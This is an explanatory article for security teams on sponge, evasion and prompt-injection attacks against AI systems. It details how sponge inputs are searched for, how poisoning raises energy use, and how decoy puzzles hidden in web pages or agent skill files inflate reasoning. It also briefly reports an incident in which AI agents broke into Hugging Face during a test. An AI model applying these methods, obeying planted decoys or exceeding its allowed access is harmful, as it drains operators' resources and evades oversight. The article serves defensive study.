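# Attacks on AI systems and the security operations centre: sponge, evasion and prompt-injection attacks

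## What a security operations centre does and how AI systems come under attack

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. Large companies and public bodies often run their own, sometimes around the clock, while smaller ones tend to buy the service from an outside firm. SOCs have traditionally been responsible for laptops, servers, networks and user accounts, and now also cover systems built on machine learning. These systems rely on a model fitted to data, whereas older software follows rules written by a programmer. They include many spam filters and fraud detectors, as well as chatbots and the agents that answer customers or write code.

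Attackers can target some such systems without breaking in, by sending an input or leaving one where the system will pick it up. *Input threats*, part of a free AI security guide from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), covers these attacks. A sponge attack uses an input that makes a model use far more computation, time or energy than a normal input would. An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained model gives the wrong answer, for example so that a malware detector passes a malicious file. Prompt injection uses text to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions. These attacks are difficult for a SOC to handle because the input may be well-formed, the account that sent it may be legitimate, and the software may be running as its developers built it.

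### One alert from start to finish

Suppose an accounts clerk opens an emailed invoice. A script in the document starts a command-line program, which fetches a second file from a server the company has never dealt with. The mail gateway logs the message, the firewall logs the outgoing connection, and endpoint detection and response (EDR) software logs the chain of programs. EDR runs on each device, or endpoint, and records which programs start which others and what files and addresses they access. It can also stop a program or cut the device off from the network. Security staff call these logs and measurements telemetry.

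The telemetry flows into the SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects and searches it and raises alerts. Here the SIEM raises an alert because a word processor has started a command-line program, which contacted an unfamiliar address within a minute. The rule behind this alert describes a behaviour. Simpler rules rely on signatures, which are fixed patterns from known attacks, such as the domain name of a criminal's server or a file's hash (a short fingerprint of its contents). Signatures rarely raise false alarms, but they only catch what somebody has already catalogued, and changing one byte of a file gives it a new hash. Anomaly detection software builds a baseline of normal activity, such as which countries the clerk's laptop connects to and at what hours, and flags departures from it. It can catch an attack that nobody has seen before, but it also flags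 harmless changes, such as the clerk working while on holiday abroad.

An analyst then triages the alert, deciding whether it is real, how serious it is and who should handle it. The analyst checks, for example, whether the IT department pushed out a script that morning and whether anyone else received the same invoice. If the answers suggest an attack, the analyst turns to a playbook, a written sequence of steps for this type of incident. The first stage is containment, in which the analyst isolates the laptop through the EDR software, ends the clerk's login sessions, blocks the server's address and pulls the email from other mailboxes. For recovery, the IT team wipes the laptop, restores the files from a backup and resets the passwords, and the SOC watches for the attacker's return.

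Most alerts never get that far, because most are false positives, alerts about harmless activity. This is largely because attacks are rare. Suppose a rule checks a million events a day, 10 of which belong to attacks. If it catches all 10 and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest, it raises about 1,010 alerts, of which roughly 1% are real. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 21 eight-hour shifts. Analysts who face such a queue start to close alerts with little review, which is known as alert fatigue, or the team makes the rule less sensitive to shorten the queue and misses some attacks. Partly for this reason, OWASP advises teams that monitor AI systems to keep revisiting their thresholds. A new detector for attacks on AI adds to a queue that is already too long, so its alerts have to be useful enough to justify the time analysts spend on them.

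### What an AI system does with an input

A classifier assigns an input to a category. A malware classifier, for instance, turns a file into numbers (its size, the system functions it calls, how random its bytes look), combines them using parameters learned in training, and produces a score *s* between 0 and 1. The operator chooses a threshold *t*, and the system labels the file malicious when *s* ≥ *t*. With *t* at 0.8, a file that scores 0.93 goes into quarantine and a file that scores 0.79 opens normally. Lowering *t* catches more malware but also blocks more harmless files. An attacker evades the classifier by getting *s* below *t* while keeping the file harmful.

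A large language model (LLM) reads text and generates more text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The application usually puts a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) before the user's question, and it may add documents from a database or the web. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the process until the model produces an end marker or the output reaches a limit. A 2,000-token answer takes about 2,000 rounds of computation, so the computing power a request uses depends heavily on how many tokens the model generates.

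An LLM reads the developer's instructions and the text of a web page that the application fetched as a single sequence, and nothing in it reliably separates the two. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), trace many weaknesses of LLM applications to this missing separation. They compare it to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs commands that someone typed into a form field.

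A reasoning model is a language model that generates intermediate reasoning tokens before its answer. It runs the same token-generation loop for longer, so a user may see a two-line reply that took several thousand tokens to produce.

An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output causes actions. Surrounding software prompts the model, checks the output for a tool call such as a web search or a database query, runs the tool, adds the result to the input and prompts the model again. A web page the agent opened in its third step may still be in the input at the ninth, when the model's output determines whether the software sends an email.

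### The AI that a SOC protects and the AI that it uses

A bank's SOC might protect a fraud classifier, a customer chatbot, a coding assistant and an agent that processes invoices. It probably also uses AI tools itself, such as a malware classifier in the EDR software, a phishing filter, an anomaly detector in the SIEM, and perhaps a language model that summarises alerts or an agent that does part of the triage.

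The SOC should notice an attack on the invoice agent, but an attack on the SOC's own tools can stop it noticing other incidents, since a malware classifier that an attacker has fooled raises no alert. Researchers have been attacking such tools for years, and Vassilev and colleagues cite published evasion attacks on detectors of malware, malicious PDF files, malicious Android apps and network intrusion. SOC tools also routinely process material written by attackers, because file names, subject lines and web requests come from whoever sent them. OWASP suggests that automated monitoring agents can help where other agents act too fast for human review, but warns that a defensive agent is itself part of the attack surface, the set of places where an attacker can try to get in.

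### Three attacks and the properties they harm

Security practitioners classify harm by which of three properties it damages. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see information. Integrity means that data and systems are free of unauthorised change or manipulation. Availability means that a system responds when its users need it. Vassilev and colleagues use the same three properties but call confidentiality "privacy", because machine-learning researchers tend to use that word for both leaked training data and stolen details of a model. For generative models they add a fourth kind of harm, misuse enablement, in which someone gets round the owner's restrictions on how a model is used.

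**Sponge attacks chiefly harm availability by slowing a service down, but they can also leave the victim with a large bill.** Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, that the attacker often leaves the prediction unchanged on purpose, so a monitor that only tracks accuracy may not detect the attack. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, separates service disruption from financial harm in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. *Denial of AI Service* covers requests that degrade a service or shut it down. *Cost Harvesting* covers usage that an adversary drives up to harm the victim financially, for example by triggering a cloud platform to add machines automatically. On such a platform, users might notice no delay while the cost climbs.

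**Evasion harms the integrity of a decision.** The model produces a wrong output, such as labelling a malicious file "harmless", although the attacker has not changed the model, its parameters or its training data. A check of the software would therefore find nothing wrong.

**Prompt injection can harm any of the three properties**, depending on what the injected text asks for and what the application can do. It is direct when the attacker is the user and types the text in. It is indirect when the text arrives in content that the model reads for someone else, such as an email or a web page, and then the user is often the victim. Vassilev and colleagues give examples of indirect injection for each property:

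- Integrity: the model produces a false summary of a source.
- Confidentiality: an email assistant forwards messages to the attacker's inbox.
- Availability: the injected text tells a chatbot that it may not use its search function, which disables part of the service.

How much the attacker knows also matters, especially for interpreting research results. In a white-box attack the attacker knows the model's parameters, and in the fullest version the architecture and training data as well. In a black-box attack the attacker can only send queries, or has no access at all. Grey-box attacks fall in between. For example, the attacker may know how a malware detector turns files into numbers but not know its parameters. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, since they use only the interfaces open to any user, and explain that researchers study white-box attacks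 mainly to test a system against the worst case. A white-box result is therefore weak evidence of what an outsider could do to a commercial product. An indirect prompt injection may not even require query access, since it can be enough to control a document that the system will later read.

### Where the categories overlap

Suppose an agent summarises contracts from suppliers, and one contract contains an instruction, hidden in white text on a white background, to carry out a long and pointless task before answering. This is prompt injection, because the hidden text makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is also a sponge attack, because it makes the model use far more computation than a normal contract would.

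The official catalogues classify the case differently. Vassilev and colleagues put it under indirect prompt injection, as "time-consuming background tasks", and note that the injected text can be quite short. MITRE lists *Agentic Resource Consumption* under cost harvesting, with prompt injection as one way an adversary can push an agent into wasteful tool calls. The clearest way to reconcile these classifications seems to be Gu and colleagues' distinction between the bottleneck, which makes the computation resource-intensive, and the delivery channel, through which the attacker triggers it. An attacker may be able to reach the same bottleneck through an ordinary query, a retrieved document or a poisoned training set. One event can therefore be both a sponge attack, which is defined by its effect, and a prompt injection, which is defined by its route.

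An analyst who treats the contract purely as a resource problem will kill the runaway job, but the next request that pulls in the same contract will start another. The response therefore has to include finding the contract.

Evasion and direct prompt injection also overlap, and only convention decides which term applies. A person who words a prompt so that a chatbot's safeguards fail to stop it has fooled a model with a crafted input, which sounds like evasion. OWASP's *Threats through use* notes the resemblance but says that people in the field typically call this direct prompt injection.

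### Neighbouring attacks, and attacks by AI

Other attacks on AI systems have different aims or happen at a different time. In a poisoning attack, the attacker plants corrupted examples in the training data or tampers with the model during training, so that the finished system fails in general or only when a chosen trigger appears. Security tools were early targets. Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against the automatic generation of signatures for computer worms, and 2008, against spam classification. Model extraction and privacy attacks work through inputs to a deployed system, but the attacker wants information from its answers. Attackers use extraction to learn details of the model's parameters or architecture, and privacy attacks to learn facts about the training data, such as whether it included a particular person's record.

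In all of these attacks, the AI system is the target. AI can also carry out attacks on others. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes how, in July 2026, a swarm of the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. Both kinds of attack can occur in one incident, when an attacker hijacks an agent by prompt injection and the agent then attacks something else. To investigate an attack on an AI system, investigators need to know what the model received. When an AI system is the attacker, the victim's SOC has an intruder in its network and may not know at first that the intruder is a machine.

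### How NIST, MITRE and OWASP divide the field

The NIST taxonomy is meant to give researchers, developers and standards writers a common vocabulary. In it, Vassilev and colleagues divide the field into predictive AI, which includes classifiers, and generative AI, which includes language models. Within each category, they sort attacks by the stage of the system's life and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. They also describe defences and their limits. The guidance is voluntary. The current edition dates from March 2025. NIST corrected the file that April and in June noted another error to be fixed in a future update.

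MITRE organises ATLAS by tactics, which are an adversary's aims at each stage of an attack, such as gathering information about the victim, and by techniques, the means of achieving them. Many SOC analysts already know this layout from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional attacks, and the MITRE data file links ATLAS tactics to their ATT&CK counterparts. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with companies including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase helped update the catalogue with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies. Many of these additions are presumably a response to the spread of agents. A new filter lets readers tell mature techniques from emerging ones. MITRE now releases ATLAS monthly, with an edition out in July 2026, so an incident report that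 cites a technique should also give the edition.

OWASP writes for people who build and run applications. Its AI guide pairs threats with controls, such as rate limits and logging, and explains where existing standards fall short. For example, OWASP finds that the international standard ISO 27002 covers logging and monitoring but doesn't detail the patterns that attacks on AI produce. OWASP is better known for its Top 10 lists, short rankings meant to raise awareness. Its 2025 list for LLM applications ranks prompt injection first and excessive resource use, listed as "unbounded consumption", tenth.

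| Attack | NIST | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP AI guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge | Energy-latency attack; time-consuming background tasks | Denial of AI Service; Cost Harvesting | AI resource exhaustion |
| Evasion | Evasion, an integrity violation | Model evasion | Evasion |
| Prompt injection | Direct and indirect prompt injection, under several goals | LLM Prompt Injection | Prompt injection |

None of these headings contains the word "sponge", which can make guidance hard to find. The text of MITRE's *Resource-Intensive Queries*, a subdivision of cost harvesting, does mention "sponge examples", and adds that a few computationally intensive queries may be harder to detect than a large number of queries that need little computation.

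## Sponge attacks: how one input can exhaust a neural network

A neural network can spend very different amounts of time and energy on two inputs of the same size. A sponge example is an input that an attacker has built to take unusually large amounts of time or energy to process for its size. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) introduced the attack and its name in *Sponge Examples*. They traced it to an energy-latency gap, the difference between the time and energy a model uses on average and in the worst case.

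The gap between average and worst-case energy use arises largely because engineers save energy by letting chips skip unnecessary arithmetic and letting models stop once they have finished. These measures reduce the energy needed for an average input, but the worst inputs still use a lot. A sponge differs from an ordinary large request because it uses an unusual amount of energy for its size. An operator can see that someone has uploaded a 300-page document, and can refuse it or charge more for it, but a 50-character sponge looks as if it will need no more computation than any other 50-character sentence.

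### Two ways to make an input expensive

The energy a chip uses on one input is *E* = (*S* + *D*) × *t*, where *S* is the power the circuits draw when idle, *D* is the extra power they draw when working, and *t* is the running time. A sponge raises *D* by keeping more of the chip busy, or raises *t* by making the model run longer.

The attacker raises *D* by reducing the number of zeros in the network's calculations. In many networks, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through ReLU(*x*) = max(0, *x*), which turns negative totals into zero. A zero contributes nothing to the next layer, so some specialised chips skip the multiplications that involve one. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) reports that an early chip of this kind halved energy use, after its designers found that zeros made 44% of operations pointless on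 average. A network with many zeros has high activation sparsity. An input that leaves fewer neurons at zero undoes the saving, often without changing the network's answer. This only works where the hardware skips zeros, and Gu and colleagues note that the standard software for graphics processors (GPUs) generally doesn't skip them.

The attacker raises *t* by making a language model handle more tokens. A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, has a vocabulary of common words and fragments, and it breaks unfamiliar text into smaller pieces. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of "Athazagoraphobia", a 16-letter word that a typical English tokeniser splits into 4 tokens, or 7 if the word contains one typing error. If the attacker then replaces every second letter with a slash, the text is still 16 characters long, but the tokeniser produces 16 tokens, one per character.

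Extra input tokens add work to each round of computation. A confusing input can also make the model write a longer output, which adds rounds. In Shumailov and colleagues' analysis, the computation needed for a translation grows with *m* × *n*, where *m* is the number of input tokens and *n* the number of output tokens. An input that doubles *m* and multiplies *n* by ten therefore requires about 20 times as much computation.

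### How an attacker finds a sponge

Shumailov and colleagues used two search methods, which need different levels of access. One of them, a genetic algorithm, needs only a measure of the energy or time each input takes. It starts with a pool of random sentences and keeps the 10% that take the most energy or time as parents. It then joins the left half of one parent to the right half of another, changes some words at random, and measures the new pool. An attacker with white-box access can estimate the energy from the number of operations inside the network. A black-box attacker can time the replies, or measure the energy where that is possible. Most of the searches levelled off within 100 rounds. On text, the algorithm began to insert backslashes, which break words into more tokens.

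The gradient-based method, L-BFGS, needs the model's parameters. It calculates how small changes to the input would affect the activations (the neurons' outputs) and adjusts the input to make them larger in every layer. Shumailov and colleagues used it only on images, because pixel values can be changed by small amounts, unlike the letters in text.

They also considered a blind attacker, who can neither query the target nor measure it. This attacker finds sponges on another model and hopes they transfer to the target.

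### Results on language models

Shumailov and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a language-understanding model, and several translation models, all from 2018 or 2019. They ran the experiments on an Intel processor, a consumer GPU and a simulator of a specialised chip that skips zeros. The table shows how much GPU energy inputs from the white-box genetic search used, as a multiple of the energy used by natural text of the same length.

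| Task | Characters | Random text | Sponge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 50 | 1.9× | 2.1× |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 50 | 13.5× | 26.6× |
| English to French | 15 | 2.7× | 4.3× |
| English to German, older model | 15 | 1.6× | 27.8× |
| English to German, newer model | 15 | 1.4× | 30.8× |
| English to Russian | 15 | 2.8× | 26.4× |

The often-quoted factor of 30 is the top of a wide range. Random text requires no search and already used a lot of computing resources on some tasks, so an unsophisticated attacker could send that instead. For translation into German, though, random text used at most 1.6 times the resources of natural text, while sponges used about 30 times as much. This is probably because random text mostly adds input tokens, while the search also finds inputs that make the model produce longer output.

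Attackers who saw only response times or energy readings also increased the time or energy the English-French model used. Blind attacks, which reuse sponges made on a different model, did much less damage. Sponges that raised time or energy use to 26 to 43 times the normal level on their original model raised it to only 1.6 to 3.3 times on other translation models. An outsider who wants a large effect therefore probably has to query the target itself many times.

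### The Azure translator test

Shumailov and colleagues ran a sponge attack on Microsoft's Azure translation service without knowing anything about its model or hardware. They fixed the input at 50 characters, kept a pool of 500 candidates and ran the genetic algorithm for 50 rounds, favouring inputs that took longest to process. They repeated the search four times. Natural text took about 1 millisecond on average, while the slowest sponges took up to 6 seconds, 6,000 times as long. Some of the translations ran to thousands of characters, yet the service still returned confidence scores above 90%.

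The 6-second response time is a more reliable result than the 6,000-fold slowdown. Gu and colleagues warn that a large ratio may only reflect a tiny baseline, and 1 millisecond is very short for a translation. Natural sentences took roughly 50 to 250 milliseconds on Shumailov and colleagues' own GPU. They suspected that Azure was caching earlier answers and returning them without running the model again. If so, the 1-millisecond baseline may partly reflect cached answers. A 6-second reply would be 60 times slower than a 100-millisecond baseline, a slowdown that is still serious but closer to the laboratory results.

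The suspected cache also seemed to hinder the attack. Inputs that were slow in one round got quick responses in the next, so the search had to keep finding new ones. With a pool of 500 inputs and 50 rounds, each run took about 25,000 requests, and the team sent around 200,000 in all, including tests. That search is much harder to hide than a single finished sponge, which may look unremarkable. The researchers told Microsoft about the problem. The result is too old to show how the service behaves today.

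### Why image classifiers are harder to exhaust

The attacks had little effect on image classifiers. Most of these models resize every picture to the same dimensions and return a single label, so the attacker can't lengthen the input or output and can only reduce the number of zeros in the model's calculations. With full access to the models, Shumailov and colleagues raised the simulated chip's energy use by 1–3%, an effect too small to observe reliably on a GPU. For ResNet-18, a widely used classifier, the share of non-zero values after the ReLU steps rose from 0.60 to 0.69, but energy rose only from 51.7 to 53.4 millijoules.

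The simulator results also imply a limit on how much energy an attack can add. On natural images, skipping zeros cut ResNet-18's energy use to 87% of what the chip would otherwise need, so an input that left no zeros could raise energy use by at most about 15% (1/0.87 ≈ 1.15). For DenseNet-161, which has more zeros to skip, the figure is 71% and the limit is about 41%. The attack can only undo the savings from skipping zeros, whereas a language model's output can keep growing until something stops it.

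Later work made these weak attacks cheaper. Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, noticed that the most expensive images all had large flat areas of a single colour. Their explanation follows the image through the first layers of the network:

1. A convolution layer compares each patch of the image with small patterns such as edges. A flat area matches none of them, so its outputs cluster tightly around zero.
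2. Batch normalisation rescales each output *x* to γ(*x* − *m*)/*s* + β, where training has fixed all four of the other numbers. For positive γ, the result is positive whenever *x* is above the threshold *m* − β*s*/γ.
3. In common models this threshold is more often negative than positive. A tight cluster around zero therefore tends to land entirely on the positive side, while the outputs of a detailed image fall on both sides.
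4. ReLU keeps all the positive values, and the chip has fewer zeros to skip.

Müller and Quiring could therefore make sponges by drawing every pixel at random from a very narrow range of colours. On ResNet-18, these images gave a non-zero share of 0.71, compared with 0.59 for natural images and 0.67 for their re-runs of both original attacks. On some other models, such as ResNet-101, the genetic search was still slightly better. They also got 0.68 on ResNet-18 by picking the 100 densest photographs from a standard dataset. A filter that looks for strange inputs would be unlikely to reject an ordinary photograph, and a camera facing a blank wall might accidentally produce images like the narrow-colour ones.

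Attempts to reproduce the original image results have had mixed success. According to Gu and colleagues, a later study found at most about 3% extra energy use and couldn't reproduce the original findings. Müller and Quiring, who used density rather than energy as their measure, got values close to the published ones. Both results could be right, because density is only a proxy for energy.

Sparsity matters more on some battery-powered sensors. Spiking neural networks pass information as brief pulses, and their chips use almost no energy when no pulse occurs. In *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026) attacked three of these networks with full knowledge of their parameters. Changes tailored to each input multiplied the number of pulse-driven operations by 1.5 to 2.6 and left at least 98% of predictions the same. A single fixed pattern, which an attacker could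 apply to every input, multiplied operations by only 1.09 to 1.24 and cut accuracy by 6 to 10 percentage points. Raptis and Stratigopoulos estimated the energy from a published figure for Intel's Loihi chip and did not measure it on the hardware. For a gesture sensor that takes one reading a second, the fixed pattern would waste about 7 watt-hours a year, less than half a phone battery's charge.

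Attackers can slow down other parts of vision systems more. An object detector proposes thousands of candidate boxes and then discards the overlapping ones, so an attacker can slow it down by making it propose too many. Gu and colleagues' survey includes one such attack that multiplied processing time by up to ten. It also describes Monteuuis and colleagues' independent test of four attacks on the YOLO family of detectors. The attacks did not transfer between versions or sizes of YOLO, so an attacker would have to know exactly which model the victim runs.

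### Sponge poisoning

In sponge poisoning, the attacker tampers with a model's training so that ordinary inputs take more computation to process. The attacker then doesn't have to send any inputs. Cinà and colleagues imagine a company that pays an outside firm to train a model, checks the trained model's accuracy and deploys it. The attack also applies to federated learning, in which many parties train a shared model by sending in updates, if the attacker controls a few of those updates.

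Normal training looks for the parameters *w* that make the model's error as small as possible. The attacker looks for those that minimise

Σ *L*(*x*, *y*, *w*) − λ Σ *E*(*x*, *w*)

The first sum adds up the error *L* over all the training data, which keeps the model accurate enough to pass the company's check. The second adds up an energy estimate *E* over the small part of the data that the attacker controls. Because of the minus sign, training increases this estimate, and λ sets how strongly.

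Cinà and colleagues measure *E* by counting the neurons with nonzero output. Shumailov and colleagues' gradient attack had used the size of the activations, but a chip that skips zeros does the same work for a small nonzero value as for a large one. Large activations also conflict with weight decay, a standard part of training that keeps parameters small. Because a count changes in jumps, gradient methods can't optimise it directly, so Cinà and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation. A neuron with output φ contributes φ²/(φ² + σ), which is 0 for an inactive neuron and, when σ is tiny, close to 1 for an active one.

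Gu and colleagues found that an attacker who controlled 5–15% of the training updates could raise energy use on a simulated chip by up to 1.57 times while keeping accuracy within 3 percentage points. They also found that repairing the model by further training was too expensive for most users. A later attack, SkipSponge, edits a finished model directly and needs less than 1% of the training data, but it raises energy use by only 1.4–13.1%.

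These factors are small compared with 30, but they apply to every request. Cinà and colleagues argue that sponge examples are impractical because the attacker has to compute a new one for each query, and that defenders can spot someone who keeps sending the same few. For images, Müller and Quiring's work weakens the argument about computation. Poisoning still has the advantage that the incoming traffic contains nothing malicious. The buyer's accuracy check won't catch the poisoning either, but comparing the model's energy use with that of a trusted model of the same design might.

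### How a sponge differs from ordinary denial of service

In a volumetric denial-of-service attack, the attacker floods a server or network connection with more messages than it can handle. Defenders respond by limiting how many requests each address or account may send. A sponge attack can stay within such a limit because it increases the work each request causes.

Suppose a translation normally takes 50 milliseconds of processor time and each account may send one request per second. One account can then occupy at most 5% of a processor. If the account sends sponges that take 30 times as long, each one needs 1.5 seconds, so the account can overload the processor without exceeding its rate limit. Rate limits still slow the search for sponges, since 25,000 requests at one per second would take almost seven hours.

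Gu and colleagues compare sponges to two older attacks on software. The first exploits regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. Many programs match these patterns by trying one alternative after another, so if a pattern is badly written, a 30-character string that almost matches can force the program through about a billion combinations. The second, a hash-collision attack, targets a table that normally finds any item in about one step by calculating its slot. The attacker sends items that all belong in the same slot, so the program has to compare each new item with every earlier one, which takes about 50 million comparisons for 10,000 items.

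Programmers can largely fix both problems by switching to a matching method whose running time grows in proportion to the text, or by adding a secret random number to the slot calculation. Neural networks have no fix as good. Nobody can work out from a model's parameters which input requires the most computation, and most of the published attacks that Gu and colleagues reviewed found demanding inputs by experiment, without establishing the maximum. Output length is also part of the service a language model provides, so engineers can't simply make every request take the same time.

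### Does a cut-off per request work?

Shumailov and colleagues propose that operators measure the resources natural inputs use before deployment and set a cut-off, with an error message for any request that reaches it. They did not test the idea, but their measurements allow a rough check. If the operator set the cut-off at three times the average for natural text, the attack on the older English-German model would fall from 28 times normal use to 3 times. The attack on the grammar task, at 2.1 times, would stay below the cut-off, though an attack that weak does little harm.

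The server still does the work up to the cut-off before it returns the error, so the operator also needs a rate limit. An account limited to *r* requests per second, each using at most *c* seconds of processor time, can use at most *r* × *c* seconds of processor time per second. In the earlier example, a cut-off of 150 milliseconds reduces the attacker's share from more than one processor to 15% of one.

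Operators can set the cut-off at a percentile of normal traffic instead of basing it on an average, which makes it easier to estimate how many legitimate requests it will reject. Gu and colleagues describe TrackShield, which defends object-tracking software and sets its limits at the 99th percentile. For a service with a million legitimate requests a day, a cut-off at that level would reject about 10,000 of them. A cut-off at the 99.9th percentile would reject about 1,000, but the attacker could make each request use more computing resources.

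In a translation service, the rejections would disproportionately affect long documents, text full of chemical names or part numbers, careless typing, and languages that the tokeniser covers poorly. The same customers would probably get errors repeatedly. A better cut-off allows for the size of the input, for example by limiting output tokens per input token. The service would then reject a 50-character sentence with a translation of several thousand characters but accept a long contract. This suits translation because longer inputs normally have longer translations, but it suits a chatbot less well, since a short question may need a long answer.

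Counting tokens is also more reliable than timing. Shumailov and colleagues found that time and energy sometimes differed by a factor of ten between two similarly configured servers. If the timer includes time spent in a queue, an attack that slows the whole service could push legitimate requests over the limit.

Many systems already limit output length, but the limit is too high to help much. Gu and colleagues cite a survey of 1,455 public translation models, of which 1,370 allowed outputs of up to 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a typical translation needs. If a normal output is 25 tokens long, a limit of 500 still allows an output 20 times as long.

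A limit must also apply before the heavy computation. One popular object-detection package has a setting for the maximum number of detections, but the software applies it after comparing all the candidate boxes, so lowering it shortens the list of results without reducing the detector's workload. Text generation mostly avoids this problem because stopping the output also stops the computation, but limiting the output doesn't reduce the computation needed to read a long input.

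Sponge poisoning can defeat the calibration. If the model was poisoned before the operator measured it, natural inputs will already use unusually large amounts of energy, and the cut-off will be too high. Cinà and colleagues also show that an attacker can tune the poisoning to stay under a known energy limit.

Even a well-chosen cut-off protects only the machine, because the person or device that sent the request still gets no answer. That may be acceptable when the threat is a drained battery. Shumailov and colleagues point out that a cut-off is not enough for the vision system of a self-driving car, which has to be designed for the worst case and may need a fallback, such as slowing to a stop and alerting the driver.

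## Sponge attacks on language models and agents

A limit tied to input length works less well for chatbots and agents than for translation. The answer to "Is this contract fair?" may need ten words or ten pages, and a coding agent may legitimately work for an hour on a one-line request. Attackers can exploit this variation to make a model generate far more text than the user's task needs.

### Why long outputs cost so much

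Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the cost of a request as

cost = *k* × (input tokens + reasoning tokens + answer tokens)

where *k* is the average cost of processing one token, including computation, memory and energy. Suppose a user asks a 200-token question, and the model generates 1,500 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer, which makes 2,000 tokens in all. If an attacker raises the reasoning to 18,000 tokens, the total becomes 18,500 and the request costs about nine times as much. The user still sees a 300-token answer.

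The formula probably understates the effect of long outputs. The model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, a step known as attention. When the output is ten times as long, attention takes about a hundred times as much work, while the rest of the computation grows only tenfold.

Reasoning models give attackers more output to inflate, because the length of the reasoning varies with the question and can far exceed that of the answer. Liu and colleagues sent the same puzzles to two DeepSeek models. V3, which has no separate reasoning stage, generated 4,148 tokens on average, while the reasoning model R1 generated 21,538. Many providers also hide the reasoning, so users are unlikely to notice when there is more of it.

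### Three ways to lengthen the output

An attacker who knows a model's parameters can search for input text that keeps the end-of-sequence token, which stops the output, improbable at every step, so the model continues until it reaches a limit. One such attack, Engorgio, by Gu and colleagues, made open models write 2 to 13 times as much as usual and typically took them past 90% of the output limit. The attack depends heavily on knowing the model. When Liu and colleagues tried Engorgio prompts on ten models without tailoring them to each model, the average output stayed below 750 tokens, less than the same models wrote for simple factual questions. The prompts also look like gibberish, and a filter caught every one.

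A decoy problem is a real puzzle that takes many steps to solve, which the attacker gives the model to reason about as it would any other task. The attacker does not need access to the model's parameters, and the text can read like something a person would write.

An attacker can also make an agent call tools repeatedly, and each call adds its result to the input for the next round. Suppose an agent starts with 2,000 tokens and each call adds 1,000. The model reads 20,000 tokens in total over 5 rounds but 1,325,000 over 50 rounds, 66 times as many for 10 times as many rounds. Providers can reduce the computation by storing intermediate results for text the model has already read, but these take up memory. Gu and colleagues report an attack that only edited the descriptions of an agent's tools. It caused chains of calls exceeding 60,000 tokens and raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times,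 while the agents still completed their tasks.

### OverThink: decoys in retrieved content

Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) describe a form of indirect prompt injection in *OVERTHINK*. The attacker puts decoy problems into content such as a web page. When a user asks an ordinary question and the application fetches that content, the model works through the decoys before it answers. The attacker wants the answer to stay correct, because a strange answer might lead someone to investigate.

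Models do not always reason longest on the problems that people find hardest. Three reasoning models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on a Sudoku, but 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models reason longest on tasks with many small steps that they can check, because a failed check makes them try again. To strengthen a decoy, the researchers had a language model write variations on it and kept those that produced the most reasoning.

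The largest increase came from OpenAI's o1 on SQuAD, a set of questions about short Wikipedia passages. Its reasoning rose from 160 to 7,440 tokens, a factor of 46, and every answer was still correct. On FreshQA, where the model read much longer pages, the same general-purpose decoy raised reasoning from 570 to 7,150 tokens, a factor of 13. The decoy added roughly 7,000 tokens each time, so the factors differ almost entirely because o1 normally used fewer reasoning tokens on SQuAD. The number of added tokens is therefore a better basis for estimating a bill than the factor.

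A decoy tailored to the page had a larger effect. On FreshQA, it raised GPT-5's reasoning to about 15,500 tokens, which Kumar and colleagues report as 27 times normal. Accuracy stayed at 86%, but the score for keeping to the user's question fell from 100% to 90%. An answer that mixed in decoy material lost half a point, so up to one answer in five may have contained a visible trace of the decoy.

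Kumar and colleagues later added tests on three coding agents, placing decoys in project documentation, code and skill files, which are reusable instructions for an agent. Decoys in skill files worked best, multiplying reasoning tokens by 12.7 in OpenCode, 4.3 in Codex and 2.8 in Claude Code. The finished programs passed all their tests. The reasoning figures understate the work in some cases, because agents also wrote extra files to solve the decoy. Claude Code's output tokens rose from 2,495 to 10,545.

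Three commercial and open-source filters for malicious prompts, including Llama Guard, failed to flag the attack. Paraphrasing the retrieved text before the model read it worked better. On a set of reasoning problems, it cut the amount of reasoning under the general-purpose decoy from six times normal to below normal, while accuracy was 50%, compared with 60% without an attack. Even then, tailored decoys raised reasoning by half, and accuracy fell to 40%. Kumar and colleagues consider the defences they tried largely ineffective, which seems too harsh for paraphrasing. Its main drawback may be cost, because a FreshQA page runs to about 7,300 tokens and rewriting one generates about as many tokens as the decoy would have added, though a cheaper model could do the rewriting.

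### ReasoningBomb: short puzzles typed by the attacker

In ReasoningBomb, the attacker is the user. Liu and colleagues trained a small language model to write short puzzles that keep other models reasoning for a long time. To score each puzzle, they trained a predictor that estimated the length of the target model's reasoning from its internal state just after it had read the puzzle. This took about 0.2 milliseconds. Running the target model took between 23 and 191 seconds per test, which would have slowed training down as the puzzles improved.

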